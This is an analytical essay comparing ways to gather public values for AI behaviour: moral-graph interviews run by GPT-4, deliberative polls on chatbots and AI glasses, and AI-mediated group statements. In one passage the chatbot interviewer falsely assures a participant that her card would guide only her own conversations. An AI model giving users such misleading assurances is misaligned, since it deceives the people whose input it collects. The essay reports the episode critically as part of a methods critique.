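1. Each participant picks one of three questions that somebody might put to ChatGPT. A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to get a ten-year-old away from his computer and on to his homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.
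2. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, interviews her about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect. It can also ask for a story from her own life, or about someone she admires, and what that person would pay attention to.
3. The model drafts a values card. If an earlier participant's card seems to express the same value, she sees that card instead. She can ask for changes until she is satisfied.
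4. She looks at six cards from other participants and selects those that would be wise to apply to her question.
5. She reads three stories by GPT-4 about people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another. After each, she answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to the question whether the person became wiser.
6. Where a majority agrees that the person did, the software adds an arrow to the graph.
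7. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, ranks the values in each context.

GPT-4 writes the stories in stages. It first groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, it then describes what both are really about, what the move from one to the other clarified, and how the items on the old card change. The story for discipline and curiosity is told in the first person by a woman who had pushed herself through routines and felt exhausted. After chatting with a friend about astronomy, she read about it for hours without needing discipline.

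### Counting endorsements at second hand

Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A. If we count only direct votes, A and D tie with one each. Klingefjord and colleagues think this wastes information, because D was judged wiser than A, which was itself judged wiser than B.

PageRank uses that information. Imagine a reader who wanders around the graph. At each step she follows an arrow to a wiser value with probability 0.85, a customary setting, and otherwise jumps to one of the three values at random. No arrow leaves D, so from there she always jumps at random. A value's score is the share of her time that she spends on it:

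B = s

A = s + 0.85 × B

D = s + 0.85 × A

Here s is the part of each value's score that comes from the random jumps, and it equals 0.05 + (0.85 × D) ÷ 3. The three scores must add up to 1, so s is about 0.18.

| Value | Direct votes | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.18 |
| A | 1 | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | 0.47 |

D now has a clear lead. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. You could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask each of them to refer you to the best person they know and then follow the referrals.

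The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design document from August 2023, defends the inference with three imaginary participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Alice has in effect called Betty wise about this matter, so it might be reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. The institute saw a possible trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom, and proposed an adjustable setting for how far endorsements should extend along such a chain.

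The inference is weaker than it looks, because Alice endorsed one of Betty's values, not Betty's judgment of other people's values. Suppose Alice's value is to follow the rules of her church, Betty's is to consult an older person she trusts, and Carla's is to think critically about all the advice she gets. Alice may find Betty's value wiser because the older people she trusts know what the rules are for. Betty may find Carla's wiser because thinking critically includes taking advice. But nobody has asked Alice about Carla's value, and she could still reject it.

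Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity, and say it seems to hold for at least one step. Their evidence is that participants accepted where their own value was placed relative to its immediate neighbours in the graph. To test the assumption, they would have to ask Alice about Carla.

### Five hundred Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a values card. After duplicates were removed, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

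The graph also had one small cycle, whose arrows the researchers ignored. In a cycle, participants judge value A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A, so no value ranks highest. The institute's design document treats cycles as a warning that groups are fighting for their interests rather than asking what is wise, and it recommends using another mechanism for such disputes.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. They also report that 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first account of the trial, reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and that Republicans said so more than Democrats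 did.

The arrows rest on fewer votes than the phrase "500 Americans" suggests. If each participant judged three stories, there were about 1,500 votes, which is an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows, or fewer if some votes went to stories that failed. The institute's first account describes a stricter test than a bare majority, in which the software dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the answers varied too much. Of the 71 candidates with enough votes to consider, it dropped two because participants disagreed about the direction. So the people who voted on a story mostly agreed, which is a real finding, though only a handful voted on each one.

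The evidence for agreement between the parties is weaker. The institute searched its data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but both judged some third value wiser than their own, and it found many in the graph. But each case requires only one Republican and one Democrat, and a sample of 500 contains tens of thousands of such pairs.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two consultations on Polis for comparison, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's request for chatbot rules and the other used the abortion question. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether participants' submissions captured what they cared about and whether they trusted the process. On abortion, however, the opening statements on Polis were 25 first messages from the chatbot interviews, typed before GPT-4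 had asked anything. Polis participants therefore voted on raw first answers, while interview participants judged cards that a language model had drafted and tidied. The higher scores may come from the interview, the better prose or the experience of having one's opinion drawn out for several minutes, so they do not show which procedure found the better-considered values.

The most interesting result concerns expertise. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to find the 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As more participants added arrows to the graph, this value rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. On the face of it, people without the experience recognised the wisdom of those who had it, without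 anyone appointing experts.

But this is only one value in one scenario, held by about 13 people. Klingefjord and colleagues do not track the other 19 values, which came from women with the same experience, though they hope the effect will recur elsewhere. A fair test would name the relevant experience beforehand and track every value from people who had it, alongside the values of people who did not, in several scenarios.

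Another result is weaker evidence than Klingefjord and colleagues claim. When participants selected cards that would be wise for their own question, they chose 38.2% of the cards written for it and 38.3% of those written for the other two questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values generalise to new situations, but they had objected to averaging by arguing that values are highly contextual. If a card about homework seems to suit a girl considering an abortion just as well, the cards may be less specific than they look. Participants were also choosing from cards that the software had picked for their similarity to the participants' own.

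### What the participants endorsed

The study's best-known result is that 89% of participants found their value's position fair, but the figure has been described in three ways. In the main text, Klingefjord and colleagues say they showed each participant her own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, then asked whether her value's position was fair. In an appendix, they say they asked participants with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value over their own, and that 89% did. They refer back to the main text for this figure, as if the two questions were the same. Edelman and colleagues have since written that 89% found both the process and its output fair.

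The choice between these descriptions matters a great deal for reflective equilibrium. Someone who ranks another person's value above her own after hearing the case for it has at least begun to change her view, but her view may not have changed at all if she only calls the ranking fair, just as a voter can accept an election as fair and still prefer the candidate who lost. The main text gives the more detailed description, and on that description the study contains no direct evidence that anyone revised a value.

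A participant edits her card at the end of the interview, before she has seen other people's cards or read a story. If a story then persuades her that her value was too narrow, she can vote that its main character became wiser, but she can't go back and revise her own card. The 70.3% who learned something about others' values may well have changed their own, and letting them revise their cards would have shown how many did.

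The omission is more awkward given the definition of "wiser", which describes a person who has learned to choose by a new value and finds that she can do without the old one. In the fifteen minutes available, voters typically did not go through this change themselves but read a paragraph about someone who had. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants could evaluate moral reasoning they had not lived through, and that their votes overwhelmingly converged. But readers might also react to a story in the same way merely because it is well told.

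### A participant who objected to her card

The paper includes one complete interview, with the participant whose first answer GPT-4 rated the most ideological of those about abortion. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own decisions, she replied that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. GPT-4 then drafted a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

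She accepted this for Christians only. In her view other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She refused again. The chatbot asked whether she would at least accept the card for her own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she wrote, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

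The chatbot's assurance was wrong. The institute was collecting values for a single model to serve Republicans, Democrats and people of every culture, and it added her value to that model's graph. There it ranked below "Faith-anchored personal growth", which directs ChatGPT to a person's conscience and her own relationship with her faith. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because it moved from a slogan to a personal value. But the participant's card omits her most definite beliefs, that one religion is true and that abortion is murder.

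People often pick up slogans from those around them without much thought, and asking about their own choices can reveal something they care about more. If the interviews were converting people against their will, those with the most ideological first answers should have been the least satisfied. Klingefjord and colleagues found no such correlation. Participants of every kind tended to agree that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

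Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus offers another defence, because a procedure for deciding how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl may be right to leave aside the moral status of the fetus. But in such a consensus each citizen has her own reasons for supporting the shared rule, and this participant's reasons counted against the card.

The conviction that abortion is murder is a moral judgment, and for someone who has lived with the question since college it may be a considered one. Reflective equilibrium would require her to defend the conviction or revise it in light of argument. The interview requires neither, because the conviction has the wrong form for a values card. The institute's design document also does not count "white supremacy" as a value, and says the interviewer should look for a relatable motive underneath, such as protecting one's community. This may be wise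 diplomacy, but it leaves the objectionable belief unchallenged, and agreement on the cards may conceal a disagreement as deep as before.

Less heated views can be lost in the same way. Ana wants a chatbot to withhold its verdict on abortion mainly because of a theory about how opinion forms in a society. The theory doesn't describe what she attends to when she advises a friend. An interviewer who asked her for personal stories and role models would probably produce a card about respecting the girl's own judgment and leave out the theory.

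Klingefjord and colleagues admit part of this problem. They ask participants which values they would use themselves, and concede that the best values for a language model may differ. For example, the card for "Igniting Curiosity" includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. Unlike a parent, a chatbot reading typed text cannot watch for these moments.

Before the trial began, the institute had warned in its design document that a chatbot that helps people put their values into words might "lead the witness" and give them values they do not hold. It also worried that the process would suit Europeans and Americans better than Nigerians, and introspective people better than others.

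### Stories that argue one way

Every story favors the move it describes. The prompts cover what the move clarified, but never what it lost. The narrator who discovers astronomy does not meet a child who is curious about everything and finishes nothing, and the participant does not read a second story about someone who trusted curiosity, drifted for years, and then learned the value of practice from a strict teacher. She can vote "no", but she has to come up with the case against the move herself.

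GPT-4 also chooses which values to pair and which of the two to present as wiser. If readers tended to agree with any plausible story of personal growth, the votes would converge, and the graph would have few cycles and follow the order set by GPT-4's stories. The study found convergence and a single small cycle, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the explanation that people share a sense of what is wise.

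A simple experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. For each pair of values, GPT-4 would write one story in which the main character moves from the first value to the second, and another in which the character moves the opposite way. Half of the sample would read each story. If most readers of each story thought the main character had become wiser, the votes would reflect the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that bias in the model could affect the stories, and that more work is needed to establish how far a convincing story can sway participants.

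They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. That would be a great improvement, and the interview about abortion shows what it could add. The participant described an actual change of mind, from thinking mainly of herself to thinking of others and of her faith. The graph has no arrow for this change, because all its arrows come from changes of mind that GPT-4 made up. Many people would dispute that she became wiser, so their votes on it would have been useful.

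### Later work

Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later. The institute warned that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had consequences some people disliked. It planned a graph with 100 questions and participants from around the world. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal that raised $5,550, Klingefjord described the next step as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning an open model. The institute's list of research projects includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for the same purpose. If a language model supplies the values and votes, such a graph may still be useful for training, but it is no longer a public consultation.

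The fullest later statement of the case is a 2025 paper by Edelman, Klingefjord, Lowe, Tan Zhi-Xuan (the critic of "preferentism") and others. It places the moral graph among "thick models of value", structured descriptions meant to distinguish a value from a passing fad, an addiction or a slogan, and an improvement in someone's values from mere drift. Edelman and colleagues hope that moral graphs could guide AI systems that represent citizens in decisions that must be made too quickly for a poll.

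Their evidence about participants still comes from the American trial. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and say it is an open question whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations. They also ask how anyone could reliably tell genuine moral assistance by an AI system from subtle manipulation. That question applies to the interviews and stories that produced the first graph.

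There seems to be no published replication outside the United States or with a newer model than GPT-4. A Nigerian or Chinese sample might reject arrows that Americans of both parties find obvious. A more capable model might interview participants better and detect when one has said no to her card. It might also write more persuasive stories, so a higher rate of agreement would not by itself be an improvement.

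### The moral graph and the six conditions

The chatbot interview does more to screen out surface preferences than any of the voting exercises. The chatbot asks a person what lies behind her first answer, which may filter out a preference she merely picked up somewhere. But the interview supplies no facts and does not check whether she is calm or self-interested. It sorts answers by their form, so it rejects a political conviction however carefully she has thought about it.

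Fifteen minutes is also very little time for an interview, a card, six further cards and three stories. Participants do it all in one sitting, without a night to reconsider their answers.

The process only partly exposes participants to counterarguments. A participant sees other people's values with reasons for them, which Polis does not provide. The software chooses stories close to her own concerns, so one may well describe someone who outgrew a value like hers. But she hears only one side of each comparison, and nobody answers her if she disagrees. The process supports revision less well, because she approves her card before she sees any of this and does not return to it.

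An arrow in the graph records that one value accounts for what was important in another, which is more than consistency and close to the mutual support that Daniels asks for. But this support holds between cards by different people. Each participant contributes roughly one card and three votes, and nothing in the procedure checks whether that person's own beliefs fit together. Participants also never see how ChatGPT would answer the girl if it followed their own cards, so they cannot test their values against a case and adjust one to the other, which is the central step in Rawls's method.

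Participants agreed about most of the arrows they judged, and across party lines, so the graph has some claim to be shared. But an average of at most about fifteen people voted on each arrow. The PageRank results also depend on chains of arrows that no single participant had considered, and nobody was asked to affirm the graph as a whole.

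## The case for deliberation among citizens

A participant in the moral graph trial who found one of GPT-4's stories naive could vote "no", but nobody asked her why or told her what she might have missed. Ana had a friend who objected and could have kept objecting. When Ana compared chatbots to a television channel that most of the country watches, the friend might have replied that nobody alone at night asks a television what to do about a pregnancy.

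Deliberative democrats think exchanges like this should happen before anyone counts opinions. They define deliberation as weighing the reasons for and against a course of action with other people, some of whom disagree and can reply. Philosophers have described an ideal version of this, and political scientists run a practical version that fits into a weekend and meets only part of the ideal.

### Acceptance by everyone concerned

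Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher behind much of this tradition, proposed a test for moral norms called (U), for universalisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, a norm passes if everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects of its general observance on each person's interests and values.

Most users might vote for a rule that chatbots should never discuss abortion. Under (U), a nineteen-year-old who has nobody else to ask must also be able to accept the rule, and so must the parents who would rather she talked to them and the doctor she might see too late. Each considers what would happen if every chatbot obeyed it. If one of them has good grounds to refuse, the rule fails. In a vote, the nineteen-year-old could lose because few people are in her position.

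Habermas tests a norm by asking whether people could accept it, so no actual meeting can prove a norm valid. But he also denies that one person can carry out this test by herself. The competent judges in Rawls's 1951 paper had to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Someone who does this alone may attribute her own priorities to the others, who are not there to correct her.

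Habermas derives (U) from what people take for granted when they argue in earnest. A person who gives reasons instead of making threats already treats the other's agreement as something she has to earn. Critics object that this ties a standard meant for everyone to one controversial theory of truth and rational argument, whereas Rawls wanted public justification to stand apart from such theories. The criticism seems right about (U) as a foundation. But someone who doubts Habermas's theory can still want to deliberate with her actual opponents, because they know things about their own lives that she doesn't and will press objections that an imaginary opponent would drop.

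Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, add a psychological reason for deliberation. Partisans tend to accept arguments for their own side uncritically and look for flaws in opposing ones. But the psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgments.

Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, turned the ideal into a model for institutions in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). In his procedure, nothing binds the participants in advance except the conditions of the discussion. They are equals, so wealth and office give no one an advantage. They must give reasons for their proposals, and saying that a proposal would suit them will not persuade anyone else. They aim for a consensus based on reasons everyone finds persuasive, though Cohen did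 not expect them always to reach one. If they fail, they vote. He thought that people who had been looking for reasons to persuade everyone would probably vote differently from people who had not.

### A survey with a weekend in the middle

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that most citizens have much incentive to deliberate. A voter whose opinion is one among millions gains almost nothing by studying trade policy, and she mostly talks to people who share her views. In a group of about thirteen, her opinion counts for something. Fishkin's deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public would think about an issue if it could consider it under good conditions. It has six steps:

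1. An advisory committee with differing views on the topic checks a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal.
2. The organisers recruit a stratified random sample of the population and, where they can, a control group.
3. Both groups answer a questionnaire before seeing any of the material.
4. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups, where a moderator takes them through the arguments on both sides without hinting at her own views.
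5. Each group agrees on questions, and experts who disagree with one another answer them in front of the whole sample.
6. Participants answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence. So does the control group, which has had no briefing and no discussion.

Groups in a deliberative poll reason together but never vote or try to agree on a recommendation. Fishkin wants each person's own opinion, and a show of hands would pressure people to go along with the crowd. Cohen's participants, by contrast, look for terms that everybody could accept.

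### America in One Room

The best-known recent example took place in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters and a control group of 844. Participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

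Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on 26 proposals that divided the parties sharply. For a proposal to qualify, at least 15% of each party had to start at opposite ends of the scale, with most of the party on the same side. Some of the changes were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
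| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The parties' average positions came closer on 22 of the 26 most divisive proposals, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group, which hardly moved. The parties came significantly closer on only five of the 21 less divisive proposals, so the weekend did not simply make everyone more agreeable. Fishkin and colleagues expected this pattern because they think partisans form their views on divisive issues without ever seriously considering the other side's arguments.

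The parties often did not move to a midpoint between their original views. On refugees, Republican support for a cut fell by 31 points, while Democratic opposition to it rose from 58% to 75%. On the savings bond, Republicans were already sceptical and became more so, and Democrats became sceptical too.

Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 moderated on all 26 proposals. People at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so some moderation was bound to happen, but these partisans moved significantly more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes. Members of each party also warmed to the other by 13 or 14 points on a "feeling thermometer", from a starting point of about 20.

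Sessions lasted 90 minutes. If each of the five issues had one small-group session and one session with experts, participants spent about 15 hours deliberating, sixty times as long as the median participant spent on the moral graph. Even so, the small groups had under ten minutes for each proposal, which gave each member about 45 seconds to speak.

No undocumented immigrants took part, because the organisers had recruited registered voters. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and their situation came up in the discussions. This does not meet Habermas's standard, because the people with the most at stake could not say for themselves how a rule about leaving the country would affect them.

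### Ten months later

The organisers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, during the presidential campaign. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from most liberal to most conservative. The participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. The remaining difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group over the same months.

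How people planned to vote is harder to explain. In October 2020, the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual result, while the participants preferred him by 28.2 points. The make-up of the two groups had stayed stable across the surveys, so dropout does not explain the gap. Fishkin and colleagues attribute it to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about who controlled Congress and were more likely to think their opinions were worth hearing. That explanation may well be right, but these findings are evidence that participants stayed engaged, not that their judgments about policy lasted.

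Fishkin and colleagues do not think the reversion matters for public consultation, because a government wants to know what people conclude while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and participants return to their usual friends and news. This is a fair defence of the poll as a source of advice, but the reversion makes it harder to call the result a reflective equilibrium. If participants reverted because they forgot good reasons, their answers in Dallas were the considered ones. But those answers were closer to a mood if participants had been carried along by an intense weekend with likeable strangers, and the Harvard handout's screen would then exclude them. The organisers could find out more by reminding participants of the arguments a year later and asking again.

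### Chatbots, agents and glasses

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has since run several polls about AI, most of them with Meta, which owns Facebook. Participants meet by video on a software platform that manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have been silent and intervenes if someone is uncivil. Democracy Technologies, a site that covers digital participation, reports that such platforms cut costs considerably, but that some experts believe people deliberate better in person.

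*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a weekend in October 2023 when 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people served as a control group and did not take part in the discussions. In the American sample, support for letting a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user fell from 44% to 34%. The average rating fell by 0.97, but this was only 0.6 more than in the control group, so over a third of the drop also occurred without discussion.

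The overall effect looks modest when participants are compared with control groups. Chang and colleagues compare changes on 36 survey items in each of four countries, a total of 144 comparisons. Participants changed significantly more than controls, or in a different direction, in 30 of them: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the discussions had an effect, but in most cases it was too small to detect. People may have had weaker and less partisan opinions about chatbots than about immigration, and so less one-sided thinking to undo.

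Chang and colleagues say that opinions that did not change are also "considered judgments", since participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. But the agenda had 38 proposals, and an unchanged rating could equally come from a participant who was not paying attention when her group discussed that proposal.

Later forums turned to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one held in October 2024 with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 controls. In November 2025, five more companies, including Microsoft and Cohere, joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in India and the United States. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants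 were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial matters but more open to it with safeguards, such as user approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the same account. Neither account of the 2025 forum reports how far opinions moved, so they do not show what the discussion contributed.

The lab's report on a separate forum that month is more informative. In it, 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives their answers before and after. One proposal was that the glasses should always process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to record:

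| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% |

Opposition rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about two. On balance, the new opponents came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. On other questions too, the share answering "don't know" nearly always fell by several points. On a new subject, a deliberative poll may do more to help people form opinions than to change them. An ordinary survey would have recorded many of these people as having no view.

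### Whether discussion drives people apart

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme, which he calls the law of group polarisation. In his account, members of a group that leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side, and they also adjust their views to fit in with the others. If he is right about deliberative polls, the second questionnaire would measure the group's influence on its members.

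Fishkin and colleagues reply that Sunstein's two causes depend on conditions that a deliberative poll is designed to prevent. Random assignment mixes the groups, and the briefing supplies arguments that might not occur to anyone present. Because the questionnaire is confidential, participants need not reveal a final decision to anyone. In Dallas, over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

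The parties' convergence in Dallas is only indirect evidence, because Sunstein's claim concerns what happens inside each small group. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) tested that claim directly. Across 21 deliberative polls, they found no strong or regular tendency for groups that leaned one way on an issue to end up leaning further that way. Fishkin is one of the researchers, but the finding is hard to dismiss because it draws on some 2,600 combinations of group and issue. Sunstein's law is still a good reason to distrust discussions that lack these safeguards, as most do.

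### Unequal voices

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cited studies of American juries, in which men and people with high-status jobs tended to talk more and have more influence. She also argued that an ideal of calm, reasoned speech favors people who have learned to speak that way. A group could therefore hear every argument in the briefing and still adopt the opinions of its most confident members.

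Moderators and speaking queues can regulate how much people talk, but they cannot ensure that others listen. A better test is therefore whether opinions move towards those of the advantaged. Luskin and colleagues tested for this too and again found no regular pattern.

Inequality can also arise before anyone speaks. In the 2023 forum, only 9.4% of the people who answered the first survey went on to take part. Among the American participants, 68% had at least some higher education. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population. This corrects the final percentages, but the groups still heard from fewer people without higher education than a true cross-section would have included.

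### Who writes the briefing

Whoever commissions a deliberative poll has considerable control over it. Participants can question experts, but unlike people on Polis, they cannot add a proposal for everyone to rate. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its own products. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The advisory committee that checked the briefing also supplied many of the experts, so its idea of balance shaped both the briefing and the answers participants received.

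The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national samples from three years of forums with Meta. In all ten, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 1 to 12 points after the forum. People may like a technology better once they understand it, and many participants tried chatbots themselves after receiving their invitation. But a slightly flattering briefing would also raise the share, so the pattern deserves suspicion.

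Other results count against a simple story of corporate influence. Participants became more hostile to glasses that record automatically and to chatbots that use past conversations without saying so, whereas a company that depends on data might have hoped for the opposite. Outsiders also vetted the material. For the 2025 forum on agents, they included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the constitution experiment.

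Choosing the questions is the harder problem, because a briefing can be balanced and still cover the wrong proposals. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab can avoid a commercial sponsor's agenda by starting from a public one. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in October 2025, it took the proposals from a Colorado law on automated decisions and recruited 202 participants across the country and 52 in Colorado. Another safeguard would be to give two groups different briefings, written by rival committees, and see whether the groups reached the same conclusions.

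### Why anyone else should defer

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that even if a deliberative poll goes perfectly, citizens who did not take part have no reason to defer to the result. The sample had a claim to speak for them because it resembled them, but it stops resembling them once its members have thought hard about the question and changed their minds while everybody else has done neither. An outsider who still holds the old majority view cannot vote the participants out and has not heard the arguments that moved them. She also can't assume that she would have joined their new majority, because some participants did not. A government that follows the poll anyway expects her to obey blindly, and Lafont thinks this is incompatible with self-government.

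Fishkin answers that the result carries weight as a recommendation, because it shows citizens what people like them would think under better conditions. This is partly right. A Democrat who learns that support for the savings bond fell by two thirds among Democrats in Dallas has a reason to reconsider the proposal, but not yet a reason to give it up. For that she needs the arguments, so that she can judge them for herself. Fishkin and colleagues report some of them. Democrats worried about the cost of such programmes given the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on regions with different living costs.

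Lafont doesn't object to that use of a citizens' sample. She wants such groups to challenge public opinion and start debates, not to settle policy without the public. Fishkin would like far more people to deliberate, with automated moderators or on a national "Deliberation Day" before an election. If most citizens took part, the gap between the sample and the public would close. But his own account of why people don't study public issues suggests that many would not take part.

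The follow-up to America in One Room makes Lafont's objection harder to answer. By July 2020, the participants' policy views had largely reverted. If a government had acted that month on what they had said in Dallas, it would have been asking the participants themselves to defer to opinions many of them no longer held.

### What the second questionnaire records

A deliberative poll records people's opinions after they have had a chance to revise them. It does not record the principles behind those opinions, or whether a person's opinions support one another. After the discussions about AI glasses, 68% agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use them in public, guided by social norms, and 65% opposed having no rules about this, so at least three in ten participants held both views. Yet only 39% wanted governments to decide, and 24% wanted companies to.

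These answers may be consistent, since a participant may count social norms as rules and think they are enough. But she may instead want a law against secret filming and not have noticed that somebody would have to pass it. Rawls's method would require her to check whether her answers conflict. In a deliberative poll, her group may raise the problem, but the questionnaire covers each proposal separately, so she can leave without reconciling her two answers. A deliberative poll therefore falls short on coherence, the fifth of the six conditions, much as the voting exercises do.

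Deliberation does better on the conditions about how people think. Participants get relevant facts and a calm setting, though nobody excludes those who stand to gain from a proposal, such as low-paid workers voting on the minimum wage. They have hours or days instead of minutes, and at least one night to think over what they have heard. They hear counterarguments from people who believe them and can reply, which neither the votes nor the chatbot interviews provided. The range of views is still limited to what one country's voters and a committee bring.

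The organisers ask every question again after the discussion, so participants can revise their answers. Comparing participants with the control group also lets the organisers estimate how much of the change came from the event, but not how much participants would have changed by thinking alone with the same briefing.

After deliberation, participants from the two parties shared views on some proposals but not others. In Dallas, most members of both parties ended up in favor of rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership. On many other proposals, the parties were closer together but still on opposite sides. Even where they agreed, the questionnaire did not cover whether their reasons were compatible, and nobody had asked them to write down a position that both parties could accept.

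## The case for AI-mediated group statements

Mediators often hear each party in private, a practice called caucusing, and then draft a proposal that all of them might accept. A language model could carry arguments between people in the same way, even if they never meet.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that writes group statements and tested it with people in the United Kingdom. They named it the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

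The argument for AI-mediated group statements starts from Fishkin's trilemma, which is that a consultation can seldom combine wide participation, equal influence and careful thought. A referendum sacrifices careful thought, while a deliberative poll includes far fewer people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that an automated mediator could ease this trade-off, because it can read far more opinions than a person can. They also point out that good consultation can be slow. American patients, experts and advocates took 20 years to work out a fairer rule for allocating donated kidneys.

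Privacy is also an advantage. Nobody can talk over participants who write alone, and they don't have to worry about what the others will think of them.

### From five opinions to one statement

Participants worked in groups of about five and spent some 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Each participant has five minutes to write her opinion in private, usually with her reasons. The average length was 65 words.
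2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each participant's opinion how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. Participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
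6. Each participant writes a critique of that statement, again in private.
7. The model drafts revised statements, using the critiques as well as the original opinions. Predicted rankings and then real ones select a winner as before.
8. Each participant chooses between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, is unaffected by near-duplicate options such as the two floors of the Chinese restaurant. A language model can easily draft one idea in five wordings, and under a rule without this protection, a popular idea could lose because its supporters split their votes among the different versions.

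The researchers made both models by further training Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, on ratings from earlier participants. When they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election mattered most.

### The experiments

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | The machine's statement and one by a human mediator | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
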